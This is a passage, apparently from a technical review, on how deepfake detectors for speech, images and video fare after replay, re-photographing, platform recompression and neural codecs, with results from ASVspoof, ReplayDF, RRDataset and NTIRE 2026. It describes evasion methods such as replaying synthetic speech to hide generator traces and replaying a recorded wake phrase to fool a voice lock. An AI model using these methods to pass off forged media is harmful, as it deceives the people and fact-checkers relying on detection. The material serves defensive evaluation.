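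- The direct-to-reverberant ratio compares the energy of the direct sound with that of everything after it. In the toy response the direct sound has an energy of 1² = 1 and the echoes have 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.3125, a ratio of 3.2, or about 5 decibels.

To measure an impulse response, engineers play a tone that sweeps through the frequencies, record it and compute the response from the recording. The response includes the fixed filtering of the loudspeaker and microphone as well as the room's echoes. It leaves out the loudspeaker's distortion, because convolution cannot create new frequencies as distortion does.

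The microphone usually matters least. Wang and colleagues left it out of a simulation of replay, reasoning that even miniature microphones respond fairly evenly across frequencies. This doesn't hold for every device, as He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) observed in *ReplayFactor* that smart glasses tend to distort the balance of frequencies more than phones do.

### Replaying a real voice to fool a voice lock

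Speaker recognition researchers first studied replay as a way to fool systems that verify people by voice. An attacker secretly records a customer and plays the recording to the system. Because the voice is genuine, a detector must look for signs of playback rather than synthesis. Malik and colleagues tested a Google Home speaker that checked the owner's voice only on the wake phrase, "OK Google". After they played a recording of the owner saying the phrase, the speaker accepted a purchase request in a different person's voice.

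Kinnunen, Sahidullah and colleagues (2017), in *The ASVspoof 2017 Challenge*, argued that replay was the greatest threat to speaker recognition and devoted that year's contest to it. Contributors in four European countries replayed an existing collection of phone and tablet recordings, using many devices and rooms. According to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019), the organisers used digital copies of the speakers' voices instead of recording them covertly, so they started with better audio than a real attacker would have had.

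Devices with several microphones can also help detect replayed speech, because a loudspeaker spreads sound through a room differently from a human mouth. *Multi-Channel Replay Speech Detection using Acoustic Maps* (2026) uses this difference. The method is useful for a smart speaker that records the sound directly, but it can't help a journalist who has received only a single-channel file.

For the 2019 contest, the organisers simulated replay on a computer so that they could change one factor at a time. They combined 27 acoustic environments with nine kinds of attack, which varied the attacker's distance from the speaker and the quality of the loudspeaker. Nautsch, Wang and colleagues (2021) report in *ASVspoof 2019* that detectors did better in rooms with more reverberation, because a replayed voice passes through the room twice, once when the attacker records it and once when it is played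 back. Applying the toy response 1, 0.5, 0.25 twice gives 1, 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0.06, which has much stronger echoes.

### Simulated and real rooms

The 2019 organisers also hid a small set of real replays, recorded in three rooms, among the test files. The table gives the EERs of the five best single systems and the better of the organisers' two simple baselines.

| System | Simulated replay | Real replay |
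|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.52% | 19.68% |
| 2nd | 1.08% | 37.04% |
| 3rd | 1.23% | 25.03% |
| 4th | 1.29% | 41.11% |
| 5th | 1.66% | 32.64% |
| Baseline | 11.04% | 12.73% |

The baseline was the worst of the six systems on simulated replay and the best on real replay. Nautsch and colleagues suspect that background noise, which the simulation lacked, contributed to this reversal, because the two sets of results agreed better in quieter rooms. The leading systems had probably also learned details specific to the simulation.

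In 2021 the organisers required teams to train on the simulated recordings and tested them on real ones, made in nine rooms with three microphones and six speaking positions. A good loudspeaker stood in for the live talker, so the detectors had to distinguish speech played once from speech that had been played, recorded and played again. According to Liu and colleagues, every team fell far short of perfect detection. Attacks that used better microphones and loudspeakers were harder to detect. Removing the pauses also made detection worse. Replay does not change the length of pauses, so the detectors must have been using what the pauses contained, such as room noise.

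This time the hidden files were the simulated ones. Although the organisers built them from impulse responses and background noise measured in the same rooms with the same microphones, the ten best systems did much worse on them than on the real recordings. Four of those systems had a detection cost above 0.99, where 1 means the detector is useless. Liu and colleagues suggest that the simulation lost traces that real playback leaves. Another possible reason is that teams could check their progress only against real recordings and so tuned their systems to those.

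Simulated tests were therefore too easy in 2019 and too hard in 2021. Liu and colleagues advise against using them to predict performance in real rooms unless the simulations faithfully reproduce the acoustics and devices.

### Replaying a synthetic voice to hide its origin

In the newer use of replay, a forger plays synthetic speech aloud and re-records it to hide the generator's traces. Signs of playback are no longer evidence of an attack, because honest people also re-record audio, as with the alleged Evo Morales conversation. Playback may even help the forger by adding the echoes of a real room to the synthetic voice.

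Müller and colleagues built a dataset called ReplayDF to measure the effect. They used 109 combinations of loudspeaker and microphone. For each combination, they chose ten real and ten synthetic clips per generator in each of six languages (English, German, French, Italian, Polish and Spanish). The four generators were Bark, VITS and two versions of XTTS. The replayed recordings total 132.5 hours, and the researchers kept the originals for comparison.

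All six public detectors tested got worse. The best of them, a pretrained speech encoder paired with AASIST, saw its equal error rate (EER) rise from 10.6% to 24.8%. The researchers then trained new versions of this design on five datasets, three times each, and averaged the results.

| Training data | EER, originals | EER, replayed | Accuracy, replayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODSS | 4.7% | 18.2% | 77.7% |
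| ASVspoof 5 | 12.5% | 34.8% | 52.8% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | 14.3% | 34.7% | 55.1% |
| Fake-or-Real | 28.4% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| In-the-Wild | 30.2% | 42.4% | 52.9% |

Only the version trained on ODSS, an open collection of synthetic speech, was still of much use at its normal threshold. According to Müller and colleagues, the versions that treated poor sound quality as a sign of synthetic speech had been trained on older datasets, such as ASVspoof 2019 and In-the-Wild, in which real and synthetic files have different noise. Those versions would also have labelled a genuine re-recorded conversation synthetic. A better threshold would still have raised the ASVspoof 2019 version's accuracy from 55% to about 65%.

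The ODSS version made the opposite error. The table shows the share of clips it labelled correctly before and after Müller and colleagues retrained it with impulse responses.

| Source of the clips | Originals | Originals, retrained | Replayed | Replayed, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 98.3% | 99.9% | 97.7% | 98.6% |
| XTTS v1.1 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| XTTS v2 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
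| VITS | 82.2% | 75.7% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| Bark | 82.6% | 83.0% | 40.7% | 56.9% |

Replay cut the detector's catch rates by 29 to 42 percentage points but barely changed its results on real recordings. On average, the detector caught 91% of the original synthetic clips and 55% of the replayed ones. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the missed clips, but at the equal error rate (EER) setting the detector would wrongly flag about 18% of real recordings instead of about 2%.

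### Noise, sound quality and retraining

Müller and colleagues checked whether ordinary noise could explain the drop. They added three kinds of artificial noise to the original files, and the detector's accuracy changed by at most about three points for any generator. The noise was mild, since the speech had between about 30 and 10,000 times as much power. The test therefore rules out faint, steady noise as the cause, but it does not contradict the SAFE results, where added noise worsened detection for all five leading teams.

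They also compared detection accuracy with sound quality in each of the 109 set-ups. Listeners rated the recordings from 1 to 5, and a program called PESQ scored how closely each matched its original. Accuracy on the synthetic clips rose with both measures, with correlations of 0.42 for the listeners' ratings and 0.51 for PESQ. The ratings therefore account for roughly 18% of the variance in accuracy between set-ups, and PESQ for roughly 26%, so a replay that sounds good can still defeat the detector.

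Bad equipment helps the forger here by hiding the synthesis, whereas in the voice-lock contest good equipment helped the attacker by hiding the playback. But a forger who also has to convince a listener cannot let the sound get too poor.

Müller and colleagues retrained the detector on clips processed with impulse responses measured in the ReplayDF set-ups. Its EER fell from 18.2% to 11.09% on replayed speech and from 4.7% to 2.2% on the originals. The test favoured the detector because the impulse responses came from the same rooms and devices as the test recordings, which a defender will rarely know. The retrained detector still missed about a third of the replayed fakes at its normal threshold. The impulse responses left out the loudspeakers' distortion, which may explain some of the remaining errors, and replay may also have destroyed some traces of synthesis completely.

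An earlier experiment by Luong, Truong and colleagues (2024), *Room Impulse Responses help attackers to evade Deep Fake Detection*, tested calculated reverberation alone, adding it only to the synthetic clips of an ASVspoof 2021 test. The EERs of two strong detectors rose from 2.34% and 2.78% to 4.00% and 5.90%. Retraining the first detector on 234 measured room impulse responses raised its EER on reverberant fakes further, to 8.30%, probably because it had memorised such a small set. Retraining with 117,000 artificial variations on those responses lowered the EER to 2.53%. Reverberation did much less damage here than replay did in ReplayDF, but the two studies used different clips and only ReplayDF also replayed the real speech, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the loudspeakers.

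### Later datasets

The *EchoFake* dataset (Zhang, Huang and Ren, 2025) contains real and synthetic speech, each with and without replay. Zhang, Huang and Ren label replayed real speech as an attack, since a fraudster might play a victim's own words over the phone, whereas Müller and colleagues label it as real. EERs from the two datasets are therefore not comparable.

A detector that Zhang and colleagues trained on EchoFake had an equal error rate of 0.27% with familiar devices and generators, and 11.86% with new ones. With the new ones, it flagged 97% of replayed synthetic clips but only 68% of replayed real ones. It could have flagged the synthetic clips by detecting the playback alone, so the 97% does not prove that it recognised synthetic speech.

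In a November 2026 paper, He and colleagues trained a detector with one part that decides whether a voice is human or machine-made and another that decides whether the recording is a replay. The EER on EchoFake's harder test fell from 11.86% to 3.05%. They then ran the same detector on ReplayDF, where it had to choose among the four kinds of recording. Its F1 scores were 38% for replayed real speech and 40% for replayed synthetic speech, while choosing among the four labels at random would give 33%. F1 combines the share of recordings given a label that belong to it with the share of recordings belonging to it that the detector labels correctly. Other designs scored below 8% and 26%, respectively.

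He and colleagues also recorded a Chinese dataset of about 185,000 replayed synthetic clips, made with 22 generators and 90 pairs of loudspeaker and recording device. A public detector not trained on the dataset recognised 55.4% of the clips as synthetic. Their own detector, trained on part of the dataset and on other recordings, chose among four labels and was correct for 97% of clips from unfamiliar generators, 83% from unfamiliar devices and 74% when both were unfamiliar. The dataset contains no real speech, so the results don't measure false alarms, and a detector that labelled everything a replayed fake would have scored 100%.

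## Do image and video detectors survive sharing, resizing and re-photographing?

Chat apps shrink and recompress images, and people photograph a screen when they can't forward the file. Detectors are less accurate on these copies, but a reported loss means little if the starting score was inflated. Many image datasets contain a clue unrelated to how the images were made, which can inflate that score.

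### File format as a clue

Cameras and websites mostly save photographs as JPEG, while generators often save their output as PNG, which compresses without rounding. If researchers collect both as they find them, only the real images carry JPEG's rounding errors. Converting the photographs to PNG does not remove this clue, because the rounding has already changed the pixels.

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs saved as JPEGs and 1,000 synthetic images saved as PNGs. A program that labels an image real whenever it finds JPEG's block edges would score 100%. If a platform then recompressed all 2,000 images as JPEGs, the program would label every one real and its balanced accuracy would fall to 50%. The long silences in ASVspoof 2019 gave speech detectors a similar shortcut.

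Ordinary training encourages a network to learn JPEG quality as a clue. *Learning Continuous Source Responses for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) compared the features of a pretrained image encoder before and after training it to separate the real and synthetic images of GenImage, a widely used collection. After training, the features separated images by JPEG quality more strongly.

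The effect on published scores is harder to measure, but two 2026 studies allow a rough comparison. Both trained NPR, a detector that examines relationships between neighbouring pixels, on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 images and tested it on the same eight generators. NPR averaged 83.8% in *Simplicity Prevails* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) and 70.6% in the other study, which first re-encoded the synthetic training images as JPEG to match the real ones. Losing a format clue would produce a drop like this. However, the image detector SAFE (unrelated to the speech contest) rose slightly, from 83.6% to about 85%, and the two studies may have used different test images, so the 13-point drop is only a rough indication of the size of the effect.

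*TextRich* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five published detectors, without retraining them, on 6,109 images of receipts, tables, posters and screenshots made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and 5,986 real ones. All the synthetic images were PNGs, while some of the real ones were JPEGs. One detector, NPR, caught 81% of the synthetic images and correctly identified 97% of the real ones, while none of the others caught more than 17% of the synthetic images. After JPEG compression at quality 65, NPR caught almost none of the synthetic images in any category.

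Wang and colleagues conclude that compression removes the features NPR uses. NPR may also have learned to treat JPEG traces as a sign of a real photograph. That would better explain why a strong blur hardly changed its accuracy, even though the blur removes more fine detail than JPEG at quality 65. But NPR cannot be relying on the format alone, because it missed nearly all the synthetic tables even when they were PNGs. Retraining it on images in a single format would help separate the two explanations.

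Image size can also reveal whether an image is real or synthetic. *DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) lists average image sizes for several test collections. In RRDataset, real images average 1345 by 1101 pixels and synthetic ones 660 by 681. In DailyBench itself, real images average 512 by 512 and synthetic ones 777 by 774. Many detectors shrink every image to a fixed input size, which removes more detail from whichever class has larger images.

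### JPEG, resizing and blur

*Learning Continuous Source Responses* tested how processing affects detectors on 20 sets of images from different generators and websites, changing one factor at a time and keeping each detector's threshold fixed. The table gives balanced accuracy. CuRe is the paper's own detector.

| Processing | UnivFD | DRCT | DDA | GAPL | CuRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG quality 100 | 74.7% | 73.4% | 85.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
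| JPEG quality 70 | 73.2% | 71.1% | 77.2% | 85.8% | 92.7% |
| JPEG quality 50 | 70.6% | 67.7% | 74.2% | 81.9% | 91.7% |
| JPEG quality 30 | 64.8% | 64.7% | 70.5% | 74.7% | 90.4% |
| Resized to half | 71.2% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| Enlarged 1.5 times | 71.5% | 68.3% | 86.9% | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| Strong blur | 74.5% | 63.9% | 70.0% | 84.5% | 90.4% |

The detectors GAPL and CuRe scored within two points of each other before compression, but under heavy JPEG compression GAPL lost 16.6 points and CuRe only 2.4. Both were tested on the same compressed files, so most of the evidence must have survived, and GAPL did not detect it. GAPL also lost 5.6 points when images were enlarged, which removes almost no information.

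CuRe differs from GAPL in several ways, including its training task. Most detectors learn from images labelled either real or synthetic. CuRe instead trains on pixel-by-pixel blends of a random photograph and a random synthetic image, and its encoder learns to estimate the synthetic share. A blend that is 30% synthetic should score 0.3.

A second step keeps only 128 directions from the encoder's 1,024 output numbers and passes them to a final classifier. To choose them, it measures how the output changes as one image gradually turns into another, using pairs of one real and one synthetic image, two real images, and two synthetic images. It selects the directions that respond strongly to changes between real and synthetic images, but weakly to changes within either group and to differences in subject matter. Two photographs can differ in JPEG quality, so this step should tend to remove directions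 that mainly track compression.

The paper's comparison of features supports this explanation. The features separated images by JPEG quality after ordinary training but mixed the quality levels together after training on blends. The experiments that removed one part of CuRe at a time used unprocessed images, so they don't show which part protects it against compression. Matching file formats in the training images is not enough by itself. CuRe's developers retrained UnivFD, a classifier on top of the CLIP encoder, on the same format-matched images, and it still lost ten points at quality 30. They tested GAPL with its released weights, so its training data may account for part of the gap.

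Jiang and colleagues removed that difference by training 14 detectors on the same set of real photographs and images from the generator Qwen-Image. They then tested the detectors on newer generators, compressing the test images at three quality levels.

| Detector | JPEG quality 90 | JPEG quality 75 | JPEG quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForgeLens | 83.7% | 70.3% | 54.9% |
| DDA | 83.9% | 77.9% | 57.1% |
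| NPR | 88.6% | 77.7% | 67.8% |
| LTD | 93.2% | 93.4% | 78.3% |
| Effort | 91.5% | 91.1% | 85.7% |
| FPD (their own) | 95.9% | 95.2% | 88.7% |

Detectors trained on the same images lost from about 6 to 29 points when quality fell from 90 to 50. Each detector kept its developers' own training recipe, and some recipes may deliberately degrade the images more than others.

A detector's results on one kind of damage don't predict its results on another. The heaviest blur lowered NPR's score by less than two points but left ForgeLens at 51.3%, barely above guessing. LTD held up well at JPEG quality 75 but fell to 77.7% under that blur. ForgeLens scored 76.5% on uncompressed images and higher on images compressed at quality 90. Compressing both real and AI-made images cannot add evidence, so ForgeLens must have misjudged the uncompressed images for a reason other than missing evidence, such as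 a badly placed threshold.

### Shared and re-photographed images

Platforms often resize and recompress images several times. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced RRDataset to measure how this affects detectors. The dataset starts with 10,000 real and 10,000 synthetic images, covering everyday scenes and six subjects where fakes could be especially harmful, including war, disasters and public health.

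They put every image through two to six rounds of sharing, about four on average, on Telegram, WeChat, Facebook, QQ, WhatsApp, X, Instagram and Tinder. Separately, they printed or displayed each original and captured it again, using four methods in equal shares: scanning a colour print, photographing a print, photographing a screen and photographing a projection.

Li and colleagues label each image by its original source, so a photograph of a synthetic picture counts as synthetic. But a detector that looks for signs of a camera may find them, because a camera did take the photograph. Replayed synthetic speech creates the same difficulty.

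The researchers trained 16 of their 17 detectors on GenImage and then on part of RRDataset. They also asked ten general-purpose models that can interpret images, including GPT-4o, to judge each picture without special training. The table shows five of these 27 systems.

| System | Fakes caught, original | Fakes caught, shared | Fakes caught, recaptured | Real cleared, original | Real cleared, shared | Real cleared, recaptured |
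|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 96.2% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 78.9% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 88.2% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 79.4% | 69.2% | 92.7% | 90.0% | 76.9% |

Of the 17 detectors, SAFE caught the most original fakes but the fewest shared ones. On shared images, it labelled nearly everything real rather than guessing at random. Many of the others did the same, which is why their accuracy on real images often improved with processing. Li and colleagues report accuracy only at a fixed threshold, so we can't tell how many of the missed fakes a lower threshold would catch.

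DIRE still worked after images were shared, but not after they were recaptured. It rebuilds an image with a diffusion model and measures the error, which is usually smaller for images that a diffusion model made. Sharing barely changed that difference. Recapture adds camera noise, glare and colour changes that a diffusion model probably cannot rebuild well, so the recaptured fakes would have had large errors, as photographs do. Li and colleagues attribute AIDE's steady performance to its use of CLIP, which describes what a picture shows, and recapture barely changes that. But AIDE also misclassified one in five of the original images.

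GPT-4o instead wrongly flagged 23% of recaptured real images, compared with 7% of the originals. For a newspaper checking photographs of printed pictures, those false alarms could matter more than the missed fakes.

Li and colleagues also tested 192 people. Those who judged pictures of war, disasters and similar subjects caught 46% of the original fakes, 23% of the shared ones and 29% of the recaptured ones. After seeing a few examples, they caught 59%, 42% and 38%. Everyone took the test with examples second, so practice may explain part of the gain. When asked which answer they lean towards if unsure, 89% of this group said "AI-generated", yet in the first test they had labelled most of the fakes real.

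### Simple classifiers on large encoders

Zhou and colleagues repeated the RRDataset test with newer encoders. They kept each encoder as released and trained only a linear layer on top, which computes a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. They trained this layer on GenImage's Stable Diffusion 1.4 set, with no degraded copies and no images from RRDataset. They also trained the NPR and SAFE detectors on that set, and used the released version of DDA.

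| Detector | Fakes caught, original | Fakes caught, shared | Fakes caught, recaptured | Real cleared, shared | Real cleared, recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 74.9% | 0.2% | 8.3% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| SAFE | 79.2% | 0.9% | 6.6% | 99.7% | 92.8% |
| DDA | 89.5% | 53.2% | 29.8% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| SigLIP2 + linear layer | 93.1% | 70.4% | 55.9% | 49.0% | 88.5% |
| MetaCLIP2 + linear layer | 93.9% | 71.3% | 71.9% | 93.0% | 79.1% |
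| DINOv3 + linear layer | 93.0% | 71.2% | 64.7% | 98.0% | 96.4% |

The two specialised detectors caught under 1% of the shared fakes, while the three simple classifiers caught about 70%. Zhou and colleagues call the MetaCLIP2 version the most robust, with about 72% accuracy on both shared and recaptured images, but that figure is only the share of fakes it caught. It also flagged 21% of recaptured real images as fake, compared with under 4% for the DINOv3 version. DINOv3 had the higher balanced accuracy on both recaptured images (about 81% against 76%) and shared ones (about 85% against 82%). The SigLIP2 version flagged half of the shared real images, so a large encoder does not by itself make a detector reliable.

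The same pattern appears on AIGI-Now, which covers nine recent generators. One half matches the file formats of real and synthetic images, and the other degrades the images heavily to remove fine traces. NPR averages about 74% on the first half and 50% on the second. The DINOv3 classifier averages 84% and 89%, so it does not depend on fine traces.

Zhou and colleagues think that these encoders learned to recognise AI-made images during pretraining. The newer encoders were trained on recent web pages, and the amount of generated material on the web has grown rapidly since 2023. For encoders trained on captioned pictures, the training data may have included synthetic images next to words such as "AI generated". Without any training for detection, MetaCLIP2 and another recent encoder matched synthetic pictures most closely to that phrase, whereas the original CLIP, released in 2021, tended to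 match them to words for their subjects, such as "portrait".

DINOv3 was trained without captions, so Zhou and colleagues compared two versions with the same design, one trained on 1.7 billion web images and the other on 493 million satellite images, none of them AI-made. On Chameleon, a collection of realistic synthetic images and photographs, the web version caught 89.5% of the fakes and the satellite version 12.1%. They treat this gap as proof that exposure to generated images is the cause, but the satellite version's training data also lacked faces, rooms and street scenes, and poor general vision could produce the same failure. A better test would use a version trained on web images with the AI-made ones filtered out.

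These classifiers catch about 50–60% of photographs in which a generator has altered one region, and they miss nearly all photographs that have only been passed through a generator's autoencoder. DDA, whose training data included such photographs, catches most of them.

*RA-Det* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a large encoder in another way. It adds a small, learned change to an image and measures how far the encoder's output moves. The output moves further for synthetic images than for real ones. In the paper's tests with mild JPEG compression and blur, detectors that look for pixel artifacts lost more accuracy than a classifier built on CLIP, and *RA-Det* did best.

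Zhou and colleagues also found that fine-tuning the encoder can reduce accuracy. A simple classifier built on one encoder scored 95.9% on Chameleon, but after light fine-tuning, which trains small additions to the network, accuracy fell to as little as 63.5%. They explain that the encoder overfitted to the single generator in the training set and lost its broader knowledge. CuRe fine-tunes the same family of encoder on the same generator and scores 93.8% on Chameleon, so the training task matters too. The results of the year's largest contest also suggest that fine-tuning works when the training data are varied enough.

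### The NTIRE 2026 challenge

*NTIRE 2026 Challenge on Robust AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with 108,750 real images and 185,750 synthetic ones from 42 generators. The contest covered images of any subject and drew 511 registrations and 20 valid final entries.

The organisers tried to remove the clues described above. They wrote a prompt from each real image so that the real and synthetic images would show similar subjects. They also matched the synthetic images to the real ones in size, shape and JPEG quality. The training set used 20 open-source generators. Most of the strongest open generators and all the commercial ones appeared only in the later sets.

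Half of the test images went through one to five randomly chosen distortions in sequence, each at a random strength. The contest used 36 types of distortion in total, from blur and noise to neural compression and attacks designed to erase watermarks. The organisers used their own detectors to find the hardest types, and they changed the types between stages so that teams could not tune their programs to a fixed list.

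The ranking used AUROC on the distorted images, averaged over an open and a hidden test set.

| Place | Team | AUROC, undistorted | AUROC, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MICV | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| 2 | Ant International | 0.997 | 0.972 |
| 3 | TeleAI-TeleGuard | 0.979 | 0.925 |
| 5 | vincentlc | 0.953 | 0.873 |
| 6 | UESTC | 0.973 | 0.868 |
| 9 | Shallow Real | 0.995 | 0.834 |

Even a fall in AUROC from 0.997 to 0.972 matters to anyone who needs few false alarms. If the scores of each class formed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.997 would mean an EER of about 2.5%, and the detector would catch about 95% of fakes while flagging 1% of real images. At 0.972, the EER would be about 9%, and the detector would catch only about 65% of fakes at the same false positive rate. Neither this ranking nor RADAR's tested thresholds.

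Shallow Real was almost as good as the winners on undistorted images but finished ninth. A buyer who compared detectors only on undistorted images would have ranked it third.

The two leading teams, both from companies linked to Ant Group, built similar systems. Each fine-tuned DINOv3 encoders, averaged the outputs of several models, and trained on a million or more images from many generators, including recent ones missing from the official training data. Each also trained on copies distorted at increasing levels of difficulty, with several distortions applied in sequence at the hardest levels. Ant International's hardest level applied six distortions to every image, more than the test did.

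Gushchin and colleagues did not test these ingredients separately, but the other entries suggest that none is enough alone. Shallow Real also fine-tuned a DINOv3 encoder with the organisers' distortions, but used a single, smaller one. Reagvis Labs averaged six models and scored 0.860 on distorted images. The vincentlc entry used a single model and distorted every training image. It beat Shallow Real on distorted images but did much worse on clean ones.

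Ant International's system has 14 billion parameters, needs 78 gigabytes of memory and checks about two images a second on a data-centre processor. A platform that receives millions of uploads a day would need many such processors. The Reagvis system fits in 4 gigabytes but is much less accurate.

The third-placed team inspected the validation images and added three kinds of distortion it thought it saw there, including the wavy interference pattern that appears in photographs of screens. This helped the team prepare for the contest, but a fact-checker seldom has a collection of similar images to help guess what happened to a picture.

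### What video coding adds

A video codec typically uses far fewer bits per picture than JPEG does. A 1920 by 1080 video at 30 frames per second and 5 megabits per second has about 0.08 bits per pixel, while a 400-kilobyte JPEG of one frame has about 1.5, nearly 20 times as many.

The codec achieves the rest of the compression by exploiting the similarity between frames. At intervals, often every few seconds, it stores a complete picture called a keyframe, much as JPEG would. It divides each frame in between into blocks and searches nearby frames for a similar block to match each one. It then stores the matching block's location and the difference between the two blocks, rounded as JPEG rounds its coefficients. The decoder copies the matching block and adds the rounded difference.

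A simplified example follows one point on a motionless wall through five frames, with a rounding step of 8. Real codecs round wave patterns across a block, but the effect is similar.

| Frame | Original brightness | Difference from previous decoded frame | Rounded difference | Decoded brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (keyframe) | 100 | – | – | 100 |
| 2 | 102 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 99 | −1 | 0 | 100 |
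| 4 | 106 | 6 | 8 | 108 |
| 5 | 101 | −7 | −8 | 100 |

The codec erased the small changes in frames 2 and 3 and exaggerated the larger one in frame 4. It would also erase a generator's faint flicker between frames and a real camera's sensor noise, which changes with every frame. Generated and real video both end up steadier, and a detector that looks for natural camera noise may find none in genuine footage.

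Keyframes can also cause detection errors. Each one replaces the copied texture with a newly encoded version, so fine detail may jump at regular intervals. A detector that treats sudden changes in texture as a sign of generation could mistake these jumps for one. Where the scene moves, the codec copies texture from its earlier position, so a trace in one frame may have come from another.

Copying also limits how much a longer clip helps. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 frames, but if most of their texture is copied from a few keyframes, they provide far fewer than 300 independent samples. Keyframes usually receive more bits than the frames between them, so an analyst may learn more by examining keyframes first.

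Platforms usually convert each upload into several versions and choose one based on the viewer's screen and connection. Two people who save the same video may therefore get files with different amounts of evidence, and the larger file is better to check.

Detectors can identify synthetic video from individual frames, without using information about motion. Zhou and colleagues applied image classifiers trained only on still images to individual frames and combined the results. This method outperformed detectors designed for video on two collections, VidProM and GenVideo. The tests did not compare the same clips before and after compression, so they don't show how much a platform's video coding reduces accuracy.

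## What happens when real content passes through AI-based codecs and editing tools?

Ordinary compression mostly removes evidence that AI generated the content. Compression by a neural network also adds traces that can resemble those left by a generator, so a detector may score a genuine recording or photograph compressed this way as synthetic.

### How a neural codec works

A neural codec consists of an encoder network, one or more codebooks and a decoder network, all trained together. The encoder turns each short slice of sound into a list of numbers. The codec finds the closest entry in a codebook, a fixed set of learned lists, and transmits only that entry's position. The decoder looks up the entry and computes a waveform from it. With one codebook of 1,024 entries, each position takes 10 bits, so 50 slices per second need 500 bits per second, compared with 256,000 for an uncompressed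 16 kHz recording with 16 bits per sample.

Many codecs add further codebooks to encode the error that the earlier ones left. If the encoder produces (5.3, 2.1) and the nearest entry in the first codebook is (5, 2), the error is (0.3, 0.1). If the nearest entry to that error in the second codebook is (0.25, 0), the decoder works from the sum of the two entries, (5.25, 2). Each extra codebook adds another 500 bits per second. With only one codebook, the decoder receives very little information and fills in fine detail from what it learned in training.

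Many recent speech generators use a language model to predict a sequence of codebook positions from text, and a codec's decoder to turn the sequence into sound. *How to Label Resynthesized Audio* (Xiao, Lux and colleagues, 2026) lists several that anyone can download, including MARS5, which uses the decoder of the codec EnCodec, and CSM, which uses Mimi's. If a calling app sent a real conversation through EnCodec, the last step would be the same as when MARS5 produces fake speech.

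### Damage to real and synthetic speech

Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, ran the ASVspoof 2019 test speech through the neural codecs DAC, EnCodec and X-Codec, as well as Opus and MP3, at various bitrates. They then tested three detectors on the output, namely AASIST, its smaller version AASIST-L, and the older RawNet2. Errors generally rose as the bitrate fell. With DAC at 0.5 kilobits per second, AASIST's equal error rate (EER) was 63.47%. An EER above 50% means the detector tended to rank real speech as more synthetic than the fakes. Reversing its answers would give an EER of about 36.5%, so the files still contained evidence of which speech was fake, but AASIST scored it in the wrong direction.

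An EER computed on coded files doesn't show whether the codec harmed real or synthetic speech, so Kim and colleagues use a mixed-pair protocol. It adds two comparisons: coded real speech against untouched synthetic speech, and untouched real speech against coded synthetic speech. The table shows the protocol applied to the invented detector from the speaker recognition section, whose scores average 0 for real speech and 4 for synthetic speech, with an EER of 2.3%.

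| | Codec A | Codec B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of real speech after coding | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Average score of synthetic speech after coding | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| EER, both classes coded | 31% | 31% |
| EER, only real speech coded | 40% | 4% |
| EER, only synthetic speech coded | 1% | 23% |

The two codecs score as equally harmful on the ordinary test, but codec A makes real speech look synthetic, while codec B makes synthetic speech look real.

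At low bitrates, DAC and EnCodec behaved like codec A. X-Codec, which also encodes the meaning of the speech, was closer to codec B. When only the synthetic speech is coded, DAC's own traces may push a fake's score further towards synthetic, so the low error does not prove that the original evidence survived. In a one-sided test like the SAFE contest's, low-rate DAC would have looked nearly harmless.

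Kim and colleagues also averaged AASIST's internal representations of clean real speech and of clean synthetic speech, then measured where coded speech fell on the line between the two averages. At 0.5 kbps, DAC moved real speech close to the synthetic region but hardly moved synthetic speech towards the real side.

### A codec trained to preserve evidence

The same researchers built a modified codec, FP-NAC, by leaving DAC unchanged and adding small trainable layers on both sides of its codebooks. The layers increase the parameter count by 1.75% and don't change the bitrate or file format. They were trained to reproduce sound accurately and to keep the output's score from a fixed copy of the AASIST detector on the correct side of its threshold by a set margin.

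| Detector | EER with DAC, 0.5 kbps | EER with FP-NAC, 0.5 kbps |
|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 63.47% | 13.66% |
| AASIST-L | 45.93% | 14.78% |
| RawNet2 | 25.74% | 13.20% |

On automatic quality measures, speech from FP-NAC scored about as well as speech from a version whose added layers were trained only for sound quality. Kim and colleagues used AASIST as the only detector in training, so the gains on the other detectors suggest that the codec does more than exploit AASIST's quirks. The gain on RawNet2 is stronger evidence of this than the gain on AASIST-L, which shares AASIST's design.

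It is less clear whether FP-NAC only preserves existing evidence. Its training rewarded detector scores that favoured the true label, whatever score the original file had. The encoder may have partly learned to recognise synthetic speech and exaggerate its traces. If so, it could fail on unfamiliar generators, as detectors do. The codec also helps only in apps whose operators adopt it, and a forger can choose another codec.

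### Detectors trained on rebuilt speech

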